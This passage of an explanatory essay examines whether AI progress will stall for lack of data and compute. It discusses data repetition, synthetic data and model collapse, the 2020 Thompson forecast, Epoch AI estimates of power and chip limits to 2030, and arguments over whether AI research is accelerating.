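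Newer designs write text one block at a time from left to right and use diffusion only within each block. With an improved network, the compute multiple was 7.8 for blocks of 32 tokens, 4.6 for blocks of 8 and 3.0 for blocks of 4. But a model that writes four tokens at a time is already close to an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues measured compute, so it is still unknown whether such a model gains anything extra from repeated text.

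All these experiments used tiny data sets compared with the industry's. Kim and colleagues' main data set was 78,000 times smaller than Llama 3's. Xu and colleagues used at most 400 million different tokens, and Wu and colleagues used at most 2.6 billion. Kim and colleagues' fitted curves suggest that the saving persists with more text, but nobody has published a test with even a hundredth as much text as a frontier training set. Models also use tens of thousands of times more data than people do, so a fivefold saving would close very little of that gap.

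### Text written by models

Models can also write training text, and they can produce enough of it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024. At that rate, they would produce 36.5 trillion words in a year, three times the length of Llama 3's training set.

Developers make synthetic data in several ways. A model can rewrite existing text, which gives the next model the same facts in different words. In Moonshot's tests for Kimi K2, a model trained once on each of ten rewritten versions of some factual text answered about 29% of a set of short questions correctly, compared with 24% for one trained ten times on the original. A large model can also write examples for a smaller one to imitate. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes a third method, used for mathematics, in which a model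 generates many problems and developers keep only those that pass checks.

The best-known objection is model collapse, which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new training set, trained the next model on that, and so on. The text got worse with each generation. By the ninth, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, in the Korean newspaper 아시아경제, compares the process to photocopying a photocopy and explains that rare cases disappear first.

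A simple example shows why. Suppose a word makes up one in 10,000 words of human text, and each model writes 10,000 words for the next one to learn from. The chance that the word doesn't appear at all is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

When each model is trained on text generated by the previous one, rare words can disappear. If a word doesn't appear in one model's output, the next model never learns it and can't pass it on. If each model copies the frequencies in its training text, and a word is expected to appear once in the first of a series of equally long generated texts, the chance that it has vanished is 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. A word a hundred times as common is almost certain to survive that long. Rare words, unusual opinions and obscure facts therefore go first, and the text becomes more and more uniform.

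The collapse depends on throwing the human text away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in each generation, the models got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then examined what happens if every generation keeps all the earlier data and adds its own. In a simple statistical model, they proved that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so that after 100 generations it is 100 times as large. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/n of the total in generation n and adds only about 1/n² to the error. The sum

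1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow. Their experiments with small language models also showed no collapse when the data accumulated.

Developers have no reason to delete their human text, so collapse is not a serious threat to a careful company. It is a greater danger for anyone who collects new web pages and cannot tell which ones a model wrote. Even without collapse, synthetic text helps only if the text selected for training is better than what the model writes on average. Selecting better text is easier in fields where answers can be checked.

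Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of hard problems, and a checking program accepts every correct solution and 1% of the wrong ones. Of the solutions that pass,

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.01) ≈ 98%

are correct, so the next model can learn from much better work than the first one usually produces. Now suppose the task is to write essays, 30% of them are good, and the judge accepts 60% of the good ones and 50% of the bad. Only 34% of the accepted essays are good, hardly more than before. Villalobos and colleagues point to AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system that learned to solve geometry problems entirely from synthetic data, as a success of the first kind. They considered it unclear whether the same approach would work where answers are hard to verify.

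### Where computing power can't replace data

For general text, developers can make up for limited data to a considerable extent by using more compute. By Villalobos and colleagues' estimate, the existing stock, repeated a few times, is enough for about 500 times the compute of the biggest runs of 2025. If Kim and colleagues' fivefold saving held at that scale, the stock would last much longer. By then, additional general text would also reduce loss only slightly. According to Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the Chinchilla formula, the limited amount of text added about 0.075 to Chinchilla's loss, but would add only about 0.01 to the loss of a model trained on 300 trillion tokens. So premise (4) is true of human text, but a shortage of it is unlikely to stop progress within the next few years.

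Average loss is a poor measure of how well a model handles rare subjects, however. Every method of stretching data also needs some data to start with, and a very small collection is still small when multiplied by sixteen. Much of what people know about running a factory or treating unusual patients isn't in any public text, and more compute can't recover it.

Private text is the largest unused source. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would postpone the shortage by only a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. It would also seriously violate users' privacy, and rival companies control different parts of the text. Paying people to write is also impractical for general pretraining. Ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds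 of billions of dollars.

Paying experts for a smaller amount of specialised material makes more sense. According to Transformer, AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers. Much of this money pays for reinforcement learning tasks. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds such tasks, told Transformer that the main limit is the number of experts. His company, for example, needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems. He said that if developers rush the work, "you'll just produce slop".

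Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, gave the publication Transformer an example of data that nobody has collected. He thinks that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and described what they were doing, a developer would need months of recordings to begin, the first attempt to train on them would fail, and learning to use this kind of data would take longer still. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought is more optimistic. He expects AI systems to find a much more efficient way of learning, after which a small sample of human work might be enough to confirm that it works in new fields. People are proof that such learning is possible. But a better learner would only need fewer examples, and each one would take just as long to arrive. If a drug trial takes three years, a model can't learn from its result any sooner.

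## Whether computing power can keep growing, and what slower growth would mean

Compute can partly replace text, so the critics' fourth premise depends heavily on whether compute can keep growing. In 2020 a group of researchers predicted that it soon could not, and enough has happened since to check their forecast.

### A forecast from 2020

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) examined 1,058 papers on five tasks: classifying images, detecting objects, answering questions, picking out names in text, and translation. Where a paper gave enough detail, they calculated how much computation the system used and compared its error with that figure on logarithmic scales. On ImageNet, the standard image test, the slope was −0.11, which means the compute required grows as roughly the ninth power of 1/error. Halving the error would therefore take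 about 500 (2^9) times the compute. The 95% interval for the exponent was 7 to about 14.

They argued that deep learning inherently requires a lot of computation. The designers of a flexible model don't specify in advance which features of the data matter, so the model has to include all of them. In one simulation, only 10 of 1,000 possible features affected the answer. A model given only those 10 needed 15 examples to reach a certain accuracy, while one that included all 1,000 needed 1,500. Penalising the second model for using many features cut the number of examples it needed to 175, but reduced computation by much less.

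For their cost projections they used a cruder measure that more papers reported: the number of processors, times their speed, times the training time. On this measure the ImageNet exponent was about 14, so reducing the error from 11.5% to 5% would take

(11.5 / 5)^14 ≈ 116,000

times the compute. They estimated the cost at about $100 billion. An error of 1% would cost $10^20, roughly a million times what the world economy produces in a year. Thompson and colleagues didn't expect anyone to pay such sums. They concluded that progress along existing lines was rapidly becoming unsustainable, and that it would stagnate unless researchers found far more efficient methods.

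The $100 billion run would have used about 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run so far, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26. That is a twentieth of the larger figure, but 5,000 times Thompson and colleagues' figure for the best image system of 2020. Technology companies also now invest sums larger than $100 billion. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*, Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that paid for far more than one training run.

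Thompson and colleagues were wrong about how much developers would be willing to pay. They had noticed that most of the recent growth in compute came from running more machines for longer, which made costs rise almost as fast as compute, and they thought this could not last, but it did. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending. In their 2020 forecast, Thompson and colleagues also estimated the cost of each benchmark separately, as if someone would have to spend $100 billion just to label photographs more accurately. A pretrained language model does thousands of different tasks, so its developer can recover the cost from many kinds of customer.

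The targets are a poor test because researchers largely moved on to other benchmarks. But Thompson and colleagues were right that returns diminish steeply and that much of the progress would have to come from better methods. They also cited compute growth of about tenfold a year between 2012 and 2019, but compute for the largest language models has not kept up that pace.

### The largest runs and the world's chips

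Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. The rest comes from better AI chips, whose computing power per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023 (3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2).

There is little evidence for the last year and a half. Fivefold yearly growth since Grok 4's release in July 2025 would have brought the largest run to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026. Companies keep these figures secret, so such a run may exist. But a leading developer evidently doesn't have to follow the trend. Sam McCandlish says in ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP.

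One source of growth will probably end soon. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. A company that wants a finished model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait and start with better chips and methods. If these improve at a combined rate g, a run that lasts L years is worth an amount of compute proportional to

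L × e^(−gL)

which is greatest when L = 1/g. With methods improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, the best length is

1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.72 years

or 8.6 months. On the current trend, developers will reach that length around May 2027, though the date could plausibly fall anywhere between August 2025 and September 2029. Without longer runs, fivefold growth would drop to about 3.6-fold unless companies added chips faster.

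The world's total computing capacity differs from the computing power used to train the largest model, because most chips are used instead to answer users' questions, run experiments or choose what people see on social media. Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. By contrast, Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the Google chips shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

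Some of the early growth was a one-off. As Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* explains, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mainly for video games, and could easily switch to designs for AI.

AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the chip supply has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025, up from 100,000 two years earlier. OpenAI's computing power therefore grew about fourfold a year, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. OpenAI still had 10% to 15% of the world's working capacity, and the five best-equipped developers together probably had less than half.

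This room for growth could disappear within a few years. If two companies with a combined 20% of the world's computing power quadruple theirs every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year, quadrupling the total each year would require spending to grow about 2.7-fold (4/1.49) a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, which is nearly 1% of the world's output, annual spending would reach $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up the economy.

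Understanding AI calculates that capital spending by the five technology companies rose from 1.33% of American GDP in 2025 to 2.3% in the first nine months of 2026. In a sign of strain, all of them except Microsoft now invest more than their operations bring in.

### The limits for 2030

Thompson and colleagues extrapolated costs, while Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined whether physical limits would allow training compute to keep growing fourfold a year. Growth at that rate would lead to a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030, or 5,000 times the compute of the largest Llama 3 model. The researchers estimated the largest run possible under each of four constraints.

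| Constraint | Largest possible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency (unavoidable delays within each training step) | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

They concluded that the run would probably be possible and that power would be the first limit. Llama's chips and their supporting equipment needed 27 megawatts. The researchers expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed again, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so 5,000 times the compute would take about 200 times the power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. They projected about 30 gigawatts for all American AI data centres. If the largest company had a third of this and used 80% of its share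 for a single run, the run would have about 8 gigawatts.

Power use has grown much faster than they assumed. AI data centres worldwide were using 29.6 gigawatts by late 2025, according to the Stanford figures in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. Over 70% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, which suggests about 21 gigawatts there. The two estimates may differ in what they include, but the country seems to have completed more than two-thirds of the growth projected by 2030 in little more than a year.

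Chips also look less scarce. The study calculated that the world would need about 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030 for one company to have 20 million. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reported in August 2026 that the world was on pace for 200 million by the end of 2028. But the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of only 1.5 million, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. A training run of the size in the study would have to connect several such sites.

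Latency may be a tighter limit than the study suggested. Each training step has to pass through the network's layers in order, and adding chips doesn't shorten that sequence. Chips also need time to exchange their results. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that moving data begins to limit training at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of the run projected for 2030, and puts the absolute limit at 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Processing more text in each step could raise both limits.

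The study mostly did not consider whether anyone would pay for such a run, and money now looks like at least as serious a limit as power. Local politics is also a limit. Protesters in many American communities object to data centres because of their effects on electricity prices, water and the environment, and many candidates campaigned against them in the 2026 midterm elections.

The largest training run would have to grow about threefold a year to get from Grok 4's compute to 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030. At 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 7 × 10^28 FLOP by then, and 2 × 10^29 roughly a year later. Premise (4) is therefore true of fivefold annual growth, which can hardly continue for another decade, but compute can still grow a great deal before it reaches a physical limit.

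### What slower growth does to progress

Under a power law, each further halving of the reducible loss requires the same multiple of compute, so compute has to grow exponentially for the loss to keep halving at a steady pace. If compute instead grew by the same amount every year, each halving would take 49 times as long as the one before, according to Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the Chinchilla formula.

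Better methods also count. Suppose compute grows by a factor c each year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor a. Halving the reducible loss then takes

ln 49 / ln(c × a)

years. The table uses the fivefold growth of recent training runs and the 2.5-fold growth of chip sales. For methods, it uses Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8-fold a year and the later estimate of sixfold.

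| Growth in training compute | No better methods | Methods improve 2.8-fold a year | Methods improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | 2.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| None | never | 3.8 years | 2.2 years |

If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, and methods kept improving 2.8-fold a year, progress would slow noticeably but not stall, with each halving taking about a third longer. To make up the difference, the yearly improvement in methods would have to double, to 5.6-fold.

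The bottom row is probably too optimistic, because it assumes research continues at the same speed without more compute for experiments. Also, some inventions, like the transformer, show most of their advantage only in large models.

Still, DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a developer can do with limited hardware. American export controls restricted DeepSeek's access to the best chips, and its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. The largest Llama 3 model used 16,000 chips for 72 days, or about 28 million chip-hours. Yet Epoch AI gave a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 a score of 136.5 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 127.7 for the Llama model. The 2.8 million hours don't include DeepSeek's earlier experiments, and the company could build on methods that richer competitors had tried.

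Computing power would keep growing for some time even if spending stopped growing. Suppose the total computing power of chips sold has been rising 2.5-fold a year and spending then stays flat. The same money buys 1.49 times as much computing power the next year, and the old chips still work. The world's stock of computing power would grow about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second.

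### Whether progress has slowed

Growth in chip sales slowed sharply after 2023, but progress on benchmarks sped up. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, whereas models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. The pace seems to have held in 2026, at about 14 points a year. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 154 in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 ten months later, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

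This doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. Companies need time to install chips and train models on them, so the 2023 surge in chip sales probably contributed to models released in the following two years. Reinforcement learning also gave developers a productive new use for the compute they had.

The acceleration may be narrower than the index suggests. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to early results on four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. For three measures, the best description was a jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast. All three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers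 haven't concentrated on in reinforcement learning. However, WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

A high score on the index also doesn't mean a model can do an employee's job well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test in which six models, including the index's top two, attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

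### The case against further acceleration

Many AI researchers expect AI to speed up its own development, which could more than compensate for slower growth in compute. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, gives the sceptical case. Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist, accepts that AI already helps researchers, but he calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Put simply, if each gain leads to a further gain only a fifth as large, the whole series

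1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + …

adds up to just 1.25 times the first gain. If each is a tenth as large, the total is 1.11.

Naam's most striking evidence comes from OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length was no greater in July 2026 than its average over the first seven months of the year. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, Naam would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, to reach about 4 hours at the same success rate. He acknowledges that the benchmark tasks are different, but the sixteenfold gap suggests that benchmarks make research look much easier to automate than it is.

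Naam also argues that progress needs exponentially more resources and that ideas become harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes similar work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last. These arguments concern a runaway intelligence explosion and offer little support for the critics' prediction of a stall. Naam expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and better AI might keep the pace from falling.

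METR's report on Anthropic, published after Naam's essay, seems to weaken his claim that progress shows no sign of acceleration. It found that the pace had nearly doubled, but this shows up only when the company's unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who sees only public models could argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model.

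A large increase in training compute could produce a one-time jump of that kind by bringing forward progress that would otherwise have come later. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered this explanation for Mythos, which cost users about five times as much as earlier models and so might be about five times as large. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which counts against this explanation.

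But METR's finding is about training compute, and companies also spend heavily on experiments and on running AI agents that do research. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster than its models' abilities. Epoch AI estimates that this spending has grown fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If automated research needs spending to rise at that rate, it can't make up for a slowdown in compute for long, because the slowdown would limit the research too.
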